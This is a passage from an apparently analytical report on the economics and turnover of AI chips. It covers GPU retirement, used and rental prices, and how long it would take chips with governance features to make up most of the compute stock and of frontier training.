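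The clearest disclosed retirement comes from Amazon. It decided to retire some equipment early and recorded $920 million of accelerated depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to Usvyatsky. It expected the same decision to reduce its 2025 operating income by another $0.6 billion. This is evidence of equipment being removed ahead of schedule, whereas a company can change an accounting life without removing anything. But Amazon's disclosure doesn't give a number of chips or say whether the equipment included GPUs. If it was mostly older CPU servers or networking gear, the early retirements are consistent with Amazon's claim that it had never retired an A100 server.

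### Short of power or short of chips

Whether an owner replaces working chips early depends largely on which resource it is short of. Suppose a 10-megawatt site full of A100s produces 100 units of computation, and new B200s would produce about 300 with the same power. If the owner can't get more power, it has to replace the A100s to get the extra 200 units. It should do so if those units would earn more per year than the yearly cost of the new chips, even though the A100s still earn more than their electricity costs.

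If the owner can get a second 10-megawatt site, it can put the B200s there, keep the A100s running and produce 400 units in total. Removing the A100s would save their running costs but would not increase output, so they are worth keeping as long as their revenue covers those costs.

A shortage of chips has a similar effect. If the owner has 20 megawatts but can buy only enough B200s to fill half of it, replacing the A100s would leave 10 megawatts idle, so the B200s should go into the empty half first. A shortage also raises the price of new chips, so each replacement has to earn more to be worthwhile.

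Brightman's argument is strongest for sites where the power supply limits how much computing they can do. He expects energy constraints to push hyperscalers towards chips that do more computation per watt, and this reasoning holds even if his profit figures are wrong. A developer that kept legacy chips to avoid chips with governance features would face the same pressure, because its old chips would use power that could run more efficient governed chips.

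In 2026, companies were short of both sites and components. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the quarter to September, below its forecast of $50.7 billion, because some partners delivered data-center capacity late. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that Microsoft also cut its spending forecast for the full fiscal year from $175 billion to $170 billion. This suggests that Microsoft had less trouble getting chips than getting places to run them, which would favour replacing old chips early to make room for new ones. But Microsoft also opened 24 data centers in that quarter, and a delayed site may be only a few months late, which is too short a time to justify scrapping good chips elsewhere.

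Component shortages, by contrast, favored keeping old chips longer. The Indian Express' *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* describes a shortage of memory chips and rapidly rising prices for memory and other chips. Meta had signed multi-year supply agreements and planned to double its computing capacity to 14 gigawatts in 2027. For a company growing that fast, removing old chips frees relatively little power. If capacity doubled every year, equipment more than three years old would use at most an eighth of the total power, so replacing all of it would free much less power than one year's new sites would add.

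An owner's existing site may also be unsuitable for new chips. Rajgopal notes that new chips may need different buildings, power supplies and cooling. The owner could then keep the old chips running until it rebuilds the site, even if it would rather use the electricity for newer ones.

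## What are used accelerators worth, and who runs them next?

When an owner replaces working chips, resale prices show what the old ones would sell for, and rental prices show what they can still earn.

### Resale prices

In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a cluster they built from 128 used V100s, Nvidia's flagship before the A100. They also collected used prices, largely from eBay. The table compares their March 2026 prices with a simple rule that prices fall 30% a year, which Epoch AI uses to work out how many chips Nvidia's revenue represents.

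| Chip | Age | Price when new | Used price | Share of new price | Share under the 30% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (16 GB) | 7.8 years | $10,000 | $60 | 0.6% | 6% |
| A100 (40 GB) | 5.8 years | $12,000 | $1,900 | 16% | 13% |
| H100 (80 GB) | 3.5 years | about $32,000 | $18,500 | 58% | 29% |

Epoch AI chose 30% because A100s and H100s appeared to sell for about half their original price two years after release, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. By March 2026, the H100 had kept twice the value that the rule implies, and the V100 only a tenth of it. Used chips seem to hold their value for several years and then lose it quickly. The curve that Cao and colleagues fitted to their V100 prices has this shape:

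**price = $10,000 × exp(−(months since release ÷ 48.3)^2.43)**

An exponent above 1 means the price falls by a larger percentage each month. The curve fits the price data almost perfectly, but it gives about $700 per V100 for May 2024, when the researchers who fitted it paid $215 each for their own. Bulk buyers may pay far less than publicly listed prices.

Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) gives much higher prices of $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100 and $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100. Barkr sells valuations to lenders that accept GPUs as collateral, so it benefits if lenders think GPUs hold their value.

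Some dealers' prices are closer to the academic figures. In *Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot puts a used server with eight H100s at $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, or about $19,000 to $22,500 per GPU, including its share of the server. He also found a board with eight A100s on eBay for $14,500, or about $1,800 each. But single A100s had asking prices of $7,800 to $18,900, which overlap with Barkr's range. Some of the spread comes from memory size, since Cao and colleagues price a used 80 GB A100 at $5,800, three times as much as the 40 GB version. In *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, Laurent (2026) warns that asking prices like these don't establish a market-wide discount from the price of new chips.

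Barkr also publishes a price index that tracks the same models over time. It rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026, so a typical model sold for 18% more even though the chips were 20 months older. The A100 curve from Cao and colleagues implies that prices fell by about three quarters over the same period. The index may mostly reflect newer chips, or either the index or the curve may be wrong about the A100.

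### Rental prices

No single series of rental prices covers 2023 to late 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a survey of more than 100 market participants about one-year contracts. Silicon Data, which sells price data, and Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, each publish their own figures. Their figures appear in *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton University's technology policy center (CITP), and in two press reports, 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* and 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026).

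Estimates of H100 rental prices depend heavily on the measure used. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions at specialist clouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large clouds charge even more and rarely change their list prices. Barkr found that Azure's asking price was $6.98 an hour in October 2025, and *AquiLLM* (2026) found the same price in September 2026, although the rest of the market had moved sharply over that year.

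| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $7–10 | Cloud prices around launch | Philpot |
| Early 2024 | Nearly $8 | Peak rate | Barkr |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | Nearly $3 | Silicon Data | 聯合新聞網 |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn | 정 |
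| October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions at specialist clouds | EconoTimes |

The rent fell by roughly three quarters between early 2024 and late 2025, then regained a small part of that. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. It thought the most likely cause was aggressive buying of computing capacity by Anthropic and OpenAI.

There is less data on A100 rental prices. Silicon Data put the price at $1.35 an hour in December 2025, and Philpot found prices from $1.29 to $3.43 in early 2026. By autumn, the A100 cost more to rent than in January, according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

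Rising rents lengthen a chip's economic life under the lenient test, because they widen the gap between what the chip earns and what it costs to run. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rates they had signed two or three years earlier. But higher rents don't make the chip more durable or efficient. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips reportedly turned to H100s, so rents could fall again once supply catches up.

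The strict test also depends on what newer chips earn, and the price series differ on this. Ornn's figures show that H100 rents rose 35% and B200 rents rose 120% between January and autumn 2026. Silicon Data's figures show that H100 rents had risen about 50% by August, and B200 rents only 10% to 20%. If Ornn is right, an H100 became more profitable to run but a worse use of scarce power for anyone who could get a B200.

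### When an old chip stops being worth its electricity

An owner should switch a chip off when its revenue no longer covers the costs that switching it off would save. Suppose an A100 and its share of the server draw 0.8 kilowatts and cost $20,000 new. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, $150 a month per kilowatt for data-center space, and 3.5% of the purchase price a year for upkeep. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) multiplies a chip's power use by 1.3 to 1.5 to cover cooling and other overheads. This example uses 1.3.

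| Cost | Calculation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.8 kW × 1.3 × $0.15 | $0.16 |
| Space | 0.8 kW × $150 ÷ 730 hours | $0.16 |
| Upkeep | 3.5% × $20,000 ÷ 8,760 hours | $0.08 |
| Total | | $0.40 |

If customers rent the chip 70% of the time at $1.35 an hour, it earns an average of about $0.95 per hour over the year, which leaves a margin of $0.55. The rent would have to fall by more than half, to below $0.57, before switching the chip off made sense. An owner that can't rent out or reuse the space wouldn't save the $0.16, so its break-even rent would be about $0.34.

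This contradicts Princeton CITP's claim that A100 and H100 rents had fallen to operating cost plus a small margin by December 2025. For the H100-class server in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, running costs are about $0.65 an hour, while a rent of $2.10 would bring in $1.47 at the same 70% usage. Princeton CITP's claim is better supported if it means that such rents don't repay the purchase price. *Who Pays for Thinking?* estimates that a new server has to earn about $2.40 per GPU for each hour of use, before electricity.

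Princeton CITP's argument about scarce power is also stronger than its claim about running costs. If a B200 uses 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server, it would need the power of 2.25 A100s, which together earn about $1.95 an hour after upkeep. At $75,000, the figure Cao and colleagues derive from the price of a full system, the B200 would cost about $2.52 an hour, including upkeep, over five years at 9.33% interest. To cover that cost and the A100s' lost earnings, it would have to rent for about $6.40 an hour, again at 70% usage. Silicon Data's B200 price in August was below that and Ornn's in September was above it, so early replacement was a close call even for an owner with no spare power.

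Whether V100s are still worth running depends on the size of the model. Cao and colleagues estimate that when V100s run a model with 70 billion parameters, electricity at US prices costs $0.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). One provider charged customers $0.88 for the same number of tokens. But the energy figures from Cao and colleagues imply that each V100 drew about 72 watts, roughly a quarter of its 300-watt rating. At full power, electricity would cost about $0.80, almost as much as the provider charged. With an 8-billion-parameter model, electricity would cost less than a cent against a price of 10 cents, so the same chips would still be worth running.

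The running costs also help explain why estimates of resale prices differ so much. An A100 with a margin of $0.55 an hour earns about $4,800 a year, so a buyer who paid $1,900 for it would get the money back in five months. Sellers wouldn't accept so little if every buyer had somewhere to put the chip. Barkr finds that an H100 server in a data center with secured power is worth more than the same server in a warehouse, so part of an old chip's apparent value may be the value of its electricity connection.

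### Where old chips go

Many old chips stay with their owners, who move them from training to inference and other lighter work. There is little public record of this, but cloud companies announce when they stop renting out a type of machine. Philpot reports that Azure retired its V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. In 2023, it had retired machines with chips dating from 2014 to 2016. These dates show how long Azure offered each type of machine, but not how many of the original chips were left at the end.

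An owner can also rent its chips to another company without moving them. Epoch AI reports that xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, another frontier developer. Chips that leave their first use may therefore still be available for frontier training, though Anthropic may not use these for that purpose.

Large companies sell other used GPUs to specialist firms, which test them, wipe any data and resell them. Philpot lists small cloud companies as the main buyers, followed by smaller businesses, research institutions and companies in regions with limited access to new GPUs. Compute Exchange, a marketplace for computing capacity, began handling used H100s and A100s in July 2026. It said that requests ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*,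 2026). The largest requests were on the scale of the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B, though they may not have led to sales.

Chips also cross borders, sometimes illegally. Barkr tells lenders to lower their valuations because US export controls have removed China as a legal buyer of advanced used GPUs. Yet *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from the Chinese price agency SMM, gives an open quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, or about $480,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. That is roughly three times Philpot's price for a used server with eight H100s. SMM cautions that one quote can't represent the market, and the server may have been new. If the gap is real, though, it gives sellers a strong reason to evade the controls.

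Some owners break servers up for parts, as the eBay board with eight A100s suggests, and others send them to recyclers. Neither group seems to publish how many accelerators it destroys. Destruction becomes more likely as prices fall toward the V100's, because testing and shipping a $60 chip may cost more than the chip is worth.

Owners don't have to scrap these chips just because they are old. Cao and colleagues stress-tested their used V100s, removed the weak ones and ran the rest for a year. Of the 128 GPUs, one failed permanently. A reset was enough to fix 50 of the cluster's 57 other incidents, and the remaining seven were failed processors or network cards.

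### How much of the stock is second-hand?

Epoch AI's estimate of installed Nvidia compute at the end of 2024 includes a rough upper bound on second-hand chips. Epoch needed this bound because its data on AI clusters might count a resold chip twice, once under each owner. This could happen because large new clusters attract attention, but owners rarely announce dismantling old ones.

The bound assumes that a GPU spends an average of three years in a data center before its owner sells it. Installed compute had been growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, so the stock three years earlier was 1/2.3³, or about a twelfth, of the current total. Even if owners had resold all of those older chips, second-hand GPUs would have supplied at most about a twelfth of the total. The true share is probably much lower, since many first owners kept or scrapped their chips.

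The result depends on the assumption that owners sell their chips after three years. If they sold after two, the limit would rise to about a fifth. The limit is a share of computing power, and second-hand chips would make up a larger share of the number of chips because older ones are slower.

A twelfth of roughly 4 million H100e was still about 330,000 H100e, slightly more than Colossus 1. The potential supply of used chips also grows with the total stock. By the end of 2028, all the chips that were running at the end of 2025, about 12 to 16 million H100e, will be at least three years old. Philpot expects chips from the current building boom to reach the used market between 2028 and 2030.

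When a frontier developer sells its legacy chips and buys governed ones, the governed share of its fleet rises, and the sale helps pay for the new chips. But the sale doesn't reduce the world's legacy compute, because someone else now runs the old chips.

The new owner may also be harder to supervise. A regulator can identify a large cloud company and inspect its sites, but it would struggle to track thousands of GPUs that a broker has split among small buyers in several countries. What a buyer could train with these chips depends on how many it can gather in one place.

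Governance features on new chips could raise the value of older chips that lack them. If some customers will pay extra to avoid licences or location checks, the older chips will rent for more than their performance justifies, and their owners will keep them running longer.

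## How fast does newly sold compute outweigh the old stock?

Old chips can run for many years and still become a small part of total compute if chipmakers sell enough new ones. How soon that happens depends mostly on how fast the compute stock grows.

### The size of the stock

In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported cumulative sales of more than 15 million H100e. By May, Epoch AI put the total for the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Part of the increase came from more complete data, because the January estimates covered Nvidia and Google only through October or early November.

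Chipmakers sold a large share of that total very recently. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the shipments counted in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The five largest designers together therefore shipped about 4.5 million H100e that quarter.

Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued through 2026, chipmakers sold another 22 million H100e from January through September, bringing the total to about 42 million.

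This is an extrapolation, but two figures that Epoch AI published in November 2026 fit it well. First, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Applying that growth to the roughly 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 also gives about 42 million. Second, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about twice Google's 976,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Growth of 2.5 times a year would also double shipments over three quarters. Both figures depend on Epoch AI's own sales estimates, so they are not independent checks.

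### Seven months or nine?

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. In October, it estimated a factor of 2.5, doubling every nine months. Both trends describe the computing power sold each quarter, but the January trend starts in 2022 and the October trend in 2024.

The different starting dates explain most of the gap. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Only the January trend includes that year. From 2024 on, the January data also show the slower pace. Total sales rose from about 0.9 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or growth of 2.6 times a year.

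Missing data may also have made the January trend too steep. The data include Nvidia from 2022 and Google from late 2022, but AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect because it estimates that the three late additions made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its table, they account for about 25% of the H100e sold then, so adding them all at once would noticeably raise the apparent growth rate.

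The nine-month figure is the better guide to the near future, though growth may be slowing further. Epoch AI finds some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but hadn't recorded any sales of it by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

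Most chipmakers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had $11 billion of revenue from its Blackwell generation. At about $37,000 per chip, that is roughly 300,000 chips. Each does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they add about 750,000 H100e.

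Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, which provides a check on this method. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell.

The other estimates use less direct evidence. For TPUs, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates the price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) describe how they first estimated Amazon's sales from two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic, which held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judged that this was about half of the total, and so settled on 2.5 million. For Huawei, they combined outside analysts' estimates, which ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for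 2025.

Epoch AI reports that most of the resulting 90% intervals span a factor of about two. This uncertainty matters less for turnover than for the size of the stock. If every estimate were 30% too low, the total would also be 30% too low, but the split between new and old chips would be unchanged. Errors that affect one generation or maker more than the others would change the split.

### The turnover formula

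Suppose all chips are legacy chips on the start date, and the stock then grows at a constant rate g. Suppose too that owners retire a constant fraction d of both governed and legacy chips each year.

After t years, the total stock has grown by a factor of e^(gt), while the original chips have shrunk by a factor of e^(−dt). The original chips' share of the total is therefore e^(−(g+d)t), and chips sold since the start date make up the rest. If a constant fraction c of the newly sold compute is governed, where c is coverage, then:

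**governed share of the stock = c × (1 − e^(−(g+d)t))**

Growth of 2.5 times a year corresponds to g = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. With full coverage and no retirements, governed chips make up half the stock after ln 2 ÷ 0.92 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. This is the stock's doubling time, because new chips equal old ones when the stock has doubled.

Retirements barely change the result. Even if every GPU failure in Meta's Llama 3 run had been permanent, which is unlikely, d would be about 0.11. Governed chips would then reach half of total compute in about eight months.

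Coverage matters much more, because chips with governance features must also outweigh the legacy chips that makers sell after the start date. The table assumes growth of 2.5 times a year and no retirements.

| Coverage | New compute needed, as a multiple of the original stock | Time until half the stock is governed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9 months |
| 90% | 1.25 | 11 months |
| 80% | 1.7 | 13 months |
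| 70% | 2.5 | 16 months |
| 60% | 5 | 23 months |
| 50% or less | — | Never |

At 70% coverage, chipmakers have to sell 2.5 times the original stock before governed chips reach half. At 60%, they have to sell five times the original stock. At 50%, the governed share approaches half but never reaches it, however quickly owners scrap old chips. If Nvidia put the feature in all its chips and nobody else did, coverage would be about 65% at Nvidia's late-2025 share of sales, and governed chips would reach half in about 19 months.

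The formula assumes that sales and the stock grow at the same rate. They didn't in 2025, when the stock roughly tripled. But sales in the last quarter of 2025 ran at an annual rate of about 18 million H100e, or 90% of the 20 million sold by then. In the formula, annual sales are 92% of the stock when nobody retires chips, so it closely fits the end of 2025.

### What happens without growth

If sales stay flat from the start date, governed chips still reach half the stock in about 13 months at full coverage. Chipmakers were already selling nearly as much compute each year as all their earlier sales combined, so they need only slightly more than a year to match the old stock. At 70% coverage, reaching half would take about 33 months.

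Turnover is much slower if the stock stops growing, because chipmakers then sell only enough to replace retired chips. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years and the ages of the old chips are evenly spread. Owners replace a fifth of the original stock each year, so half of the stock is governed after 2.5 years. If owners instead retired a random fifth of all chips each year, the formula gives 3.5 years, because some of the retired chips would already be governed.

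The next table gives the months until half the stock is governed, assuming full coverage and the same lifespan for every chip. Growth of 1.3 times a year is roughly what constant spending would produce, since AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI.

| Growth of sales and stock | 3-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 8 months | 9 months | 9 months |
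| 1.3 times a year | 15 months | 21 months | 23 months |
| None | 18 months | 30 months | 36 months |

Whether accelerators last three years or six is disputed, but at the recent growth rate the difference would therefore change the wait by less than a month. The longer life would double the wait only if the stock had stopped growing.

### From sale to operation

These times refer to chips sold, and a chip can't do any training until it is installed. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 said it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI points out that the full delay can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, before the cloud company receives them.

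A constant delay between sale and operation postpones the date by the length of the delay, because the chips operating today are those sold by an earlier date. Governed chips would make up half of the compute in operation after nine months with no delay, 12 months with a one-quarter delay, and 15 months with a two-quarter delay. At recent growth rates, this delay changes the date more than varying chip lifespan across its whole plausible range does.

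### Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell

Nvidia's past chip generations can be used to test the formula, because each one replaced the last in the way that chips with a new feature would replace chips without it. Epoch AI estimated each generation's share of installed Nvidia compute for every quarter from 2017 to 2024. Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, first appears in the second quarter of 2020, and Hopper in the first quarter of 2023.

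These installed shares don't include Blackwell, but the sales estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 do. Those estimates begin in 2022, so the sales columns below add about 330,000 H100e for older Nvidia chips, based on the installed compute at the end of 2021. The last column applies the formula with full coverage, no retirements and growth of 2.3 times a year, the rate for installed Nvidia compute between 2019 and 2024.

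| Quarters after the first | Ampere, installed | Hopper, installed | Hopper, sold | Blackwell, sold | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 3% | 9% | 6% | 27% | 19% |
| 2 | 24% | 17% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| 3 | 36% | 33% | 32% | 52% | 46% |
| 4 | 49% | 49% | 48% | — | 57% |
| 5 | 59% | 59% | 61% | — | 65% |

Ampere and Hopper each passed half of installed Nvidia compute in the fifth quarter after they first appeared, having reached 49% a quarter earlier. The transition therefore took 12 to 15 months, depending on when in the first quarter the chips arrived, compared with the ten months given by the formula.

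The gradual switch between chip generations can explain the difference. The formula assumes that every chip sold after the start date is new, but Nvidia kept selling the previous generation while it increased production of the next. Hopper made up only 8% of the compute Nvidia sold in Hopper's first quarter on sale, then 42%, 70% and 87% in the next three.

If coverage climbs steadily from zero to 100%, the ramp delays the halfway date by slightly more than half its length. A six-month ramp adds about three months and a nine-month ramp adds nearly five, which would raise the formula's estimate from ten months to between 13 and 15.

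Blackwell was faster. In the third quarter of 2025, three quarters after its first sales, it passed half of all the compute Nvidia had sold up to then. Epoch AI undercounts Blackwell chips, so this may have happened even earlier.

One reason for this speed is that Blackwell started with a higher share, making up 41% of the compute Nvidia sold in Blackwell's first quarter and 77% in its second. A new generation's share of computing power also rises faster than its share of revenue. The B200 does about 2.5 times as much computation as an H100 for roughly 1.5 times the price, so revenue figures understate how quickly it displaced older chips.

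The market was also growing faster when Blackwell launched than when Hopper did. Nvidia's total sales were almost flat during Hopper's first half year, at 70,000 to 80,000 H100e a quarter, so even a large share of them added little to the existing stock. Total sales rose from 1.2 million H100e in Blackwell's first quarter to 1.7 million in its second.

Blackwell has a majority only among Nvidia's chips. At the end of September 2025, Blackwell made up just over a third of the compute that all the major designers had sold. A feature that only Nvidia adopted would likewise cover a smaller share of all compute sold than of Nvidia's.

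The installed shares for Ampere and Hopper are also less certain than they appear in the table. Epoch AI took the mix of generations from publicly known clusters, which account for only about 20% of Nvidia's data-center sales, and assumed that the rest had the same mix. If public clusters have a larger share of new chips than private ones, the real transitions were slower. Hopper's sales, which Epoch AI estimated mainly from revenue, follow almost the same path, which gives the installed shares some support.

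### Why Epoch's "around 4 years" is longer

Epoch AI also writes that older generations tend to fall below half of the total "around 4 years after their introduction". Those four years start when the old chip is introduced, not when its replacement is, so this figure and a transition of five quarters can both be true.

Ampere fell below half in the first quarter of 2024, 3.75 years after it first appeared. Hopper came into operation 2.75 years into that period and took only one more year to push Ampere below half. Similarly, Volta, the generation of the V100, took about 4.5 years to fall below half, but Ampere didn't arrive until more than three years into that period.

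For governed chips, replacement starts when the new chips ship in volume, so the five-quarter figure is the relevant one. Adding four years to that date would wrongly include the time between chip generations. Epoch AI's review of its 2025 findings gives a figure of up to three years for new flagships, but this may be measured from an earlier milestone, such as a chip's announcement. If it is measured from when the first chips began operating, it is far too long for Ampere or Hopper.

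### What could slow growth

Money may be the first limit. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They can borrow the difference, but doing so for many years is harder. Spending on AI was also approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output.

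If spending stopped growing on the start date, compute sales would still grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year as chips became more cost-effective. Governed chips would then reach half the stock in about 11.5 months at full coverage, compared with nine months at the recent growth rate. At 70% coverage, they would take about 25 months instead of 16.

A slowdown that began years before the start date would delay the transition more. The old stock would be larger relative to annual sales, so new chips would take longer to match it. After many years of 1.3-fold annual growth, new chips with a five-year life would take about 21 months to make up half of the compute in use, even at full coverage.

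Component supply could also limit sales. In 2025, the bottlenecks in AI chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A severe shortage could reduce sales rather than just slow their growth. If sales fell by half on the start date and stayed there, governed chips would need about 26 months to reach half the stock at full coverage. Owners would also have more reason to keep their old chips, which could slow turnover further.

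Power is a growing constraint too. Epoch AI estimated, as reported in The Decoder, that the chips sold by late 2025 needed more than 10 gigawatts. By July 2026, it put worldwide AI power use at tens of gigawatts. New chips need less power for the same work, but this only partly offsets the growth in computing. OpenAI's data-center power tripled in 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold. At the same ratio, if the world's compute grew 2.5 times a year, its power use would nearly double each year.

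A power shortage would limit how much the stock could grow, but more efficient new chips would shorten the transition even if owners didn't replace old ones early. Suppose total power is fixed and governed chips do twice as much computation per watt as legacy chips. Governed chips would then supply half of the compute once they used a third of the power. If owners replaced a fifth of the original legacy stock each year, governed chips would reach that point in 20 months, compared with 30 if they were no more efficient than legacy chips.

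## How soon does a new chip take over frontier training?

At recent growth rates, new chips make up more than half of the total stock within about a year. Frontier training could switch to them earlier or later than that, because a few developers choose the chips for the largest runs.

### How long old chips stay at the frontier

To measure frontier life, Epoch AI matched its database of notable AI models with its database of AI hardware. After leaving out consumer graphics cards, it had 149 frontier models (those in the top ten by training compute at release) and 14 chip designs. Four models used more than one design, and Epoch AI counted each one under every design it used.

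Epoch AI based its seven-month cut-off on the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same chip design. For the V100 and later designs, 95% of these gaps were seven months or less. Two designs were excluded because they had been used to train a frontier model too recently.

| Designs | Number | Median frontier life | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
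| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |
| All | 12 | 2.7 years | 0.6–4.5 years |

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), gives recent chip generations a frontier life of roughly four years. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, which are a median of 2.7 years overall and 3.9 years for recent generations. IFP may have rounded the 3.9.

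Four years is the better guide to modern chips because, before the V100, developers spread frontier training over many designs. Each of those designs trained an average of only 2.1 frontier models, compared with 9.3 for designs from the V100 on. But the four-year figure is the median of only five designs, so it is the lifespan of the one in the middle.

The estimate has errors in both directions. Epoch AI dates a chip's exit by a model's publication, which can come weeks or months after training ends, so true frontier lives are slightly shorter. But the two designs it left out were still in use and may last longer than the rest. Epoch AI also couldn't identify the chips behind some frontier models, though it found only nine cases that could affect the result. This problem will grow if developers disclose less about their hardware, because seven months without a known model will then be weaker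 evidence that a chip has left the frontier.

Future chips may be used for frontier training for less time than past ones. IFP points out that Nvidia used to release a new generation every two to three years and now does so about once a year. IFP therefore expects developers to move on from each chip sooner.

Even if frontier lives stay at four years, new chips can take over most frontier training well before an old chip's last frontier model.

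### From first shipments to most new models

The first models trained on a new chip have come out roughly a year after it started shipping in volume. For the three older chips in this table, the third column comes from Epoch AI's count of notable models, which are highly cited or state-of-the-art but not necessarily among the largest.

| Chip | First volume shipments or installations | First known model | Lag |
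|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | January 2018 | Under a year |
| A100 | Second quarter of 2020 | April 2021 | 10–13 months |
| H100 | First quarter of 2023 | November 2023 | 8–11 months |
| Blackwell | November 2024 to January 2025 | December 2025 | 10–13 months |

Models trained with the most compute can take longer to appear. Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on H100s with about twice the compute of GPT-4, came out in July 2024, about a year and a half after H100s first appeared in the installed stock. It may not have been the first frontier model trained on H100s.

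Google's TPUs don't fit in this table because Google can start using them internally well before it offers them to customers. The first notable model trained on TPU v3 came out in late 2018, and the first on TPU v4 in late 2021.

Epoch AI's count also shows how quickly each chip became the usual choice. The next table gives the approximate number of new notable models trained on each of five chip designs.

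| Year | V100 | TPU v3 | A100 | TPU v4 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| 2023 | 10 | 1 | 34 | 8 | 1 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| 2025, to early August | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The A100 trained just over half of these models in 2022, the second full year after its release. The H100 trained almost half in 2024 and nearly all of the few recorded in 2025. TPU v4 overtook TPU v3 within about a year of training its first model.

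Old chips can also stay in use after a newer one becomes dominant. The V100 still trained ten notable models in 2023, a year after the A100 had become dominant. Many notable models come from universities and smaller companies, which often can't get the newest chips, so counting notable models probably makes turnover at the frontier look slower than it was.

### OpenAI's move to Blackwell

The best evidence on the newest generation of chips is about OpenAI, whose models can be followed from one chip generation to the next. Most of that evidence comes from Nvidia, which has an interest in advertising its latest product.

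OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). Nvidia reports that OpenAI trained it on both Hopper and GB200 systems. The GB200 is a version of Blackwell that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 linked GPUs. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, OpenAI named the H100, H200 and GB200 as the basis of its large-scale training infrastructure, but did not say how much of GPT-5.2 each one trained.

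GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, followed in February 2026. Nvidia claims that OpenAI trained it "entirely" on GB200s, but in OpenAI's announcement, as reported by Neowin, the company says only that it trained the model with them. The difference could matter because, if OpenAI started from an existing model and trained it further, much of the earlier training may have run on Hopper chips.

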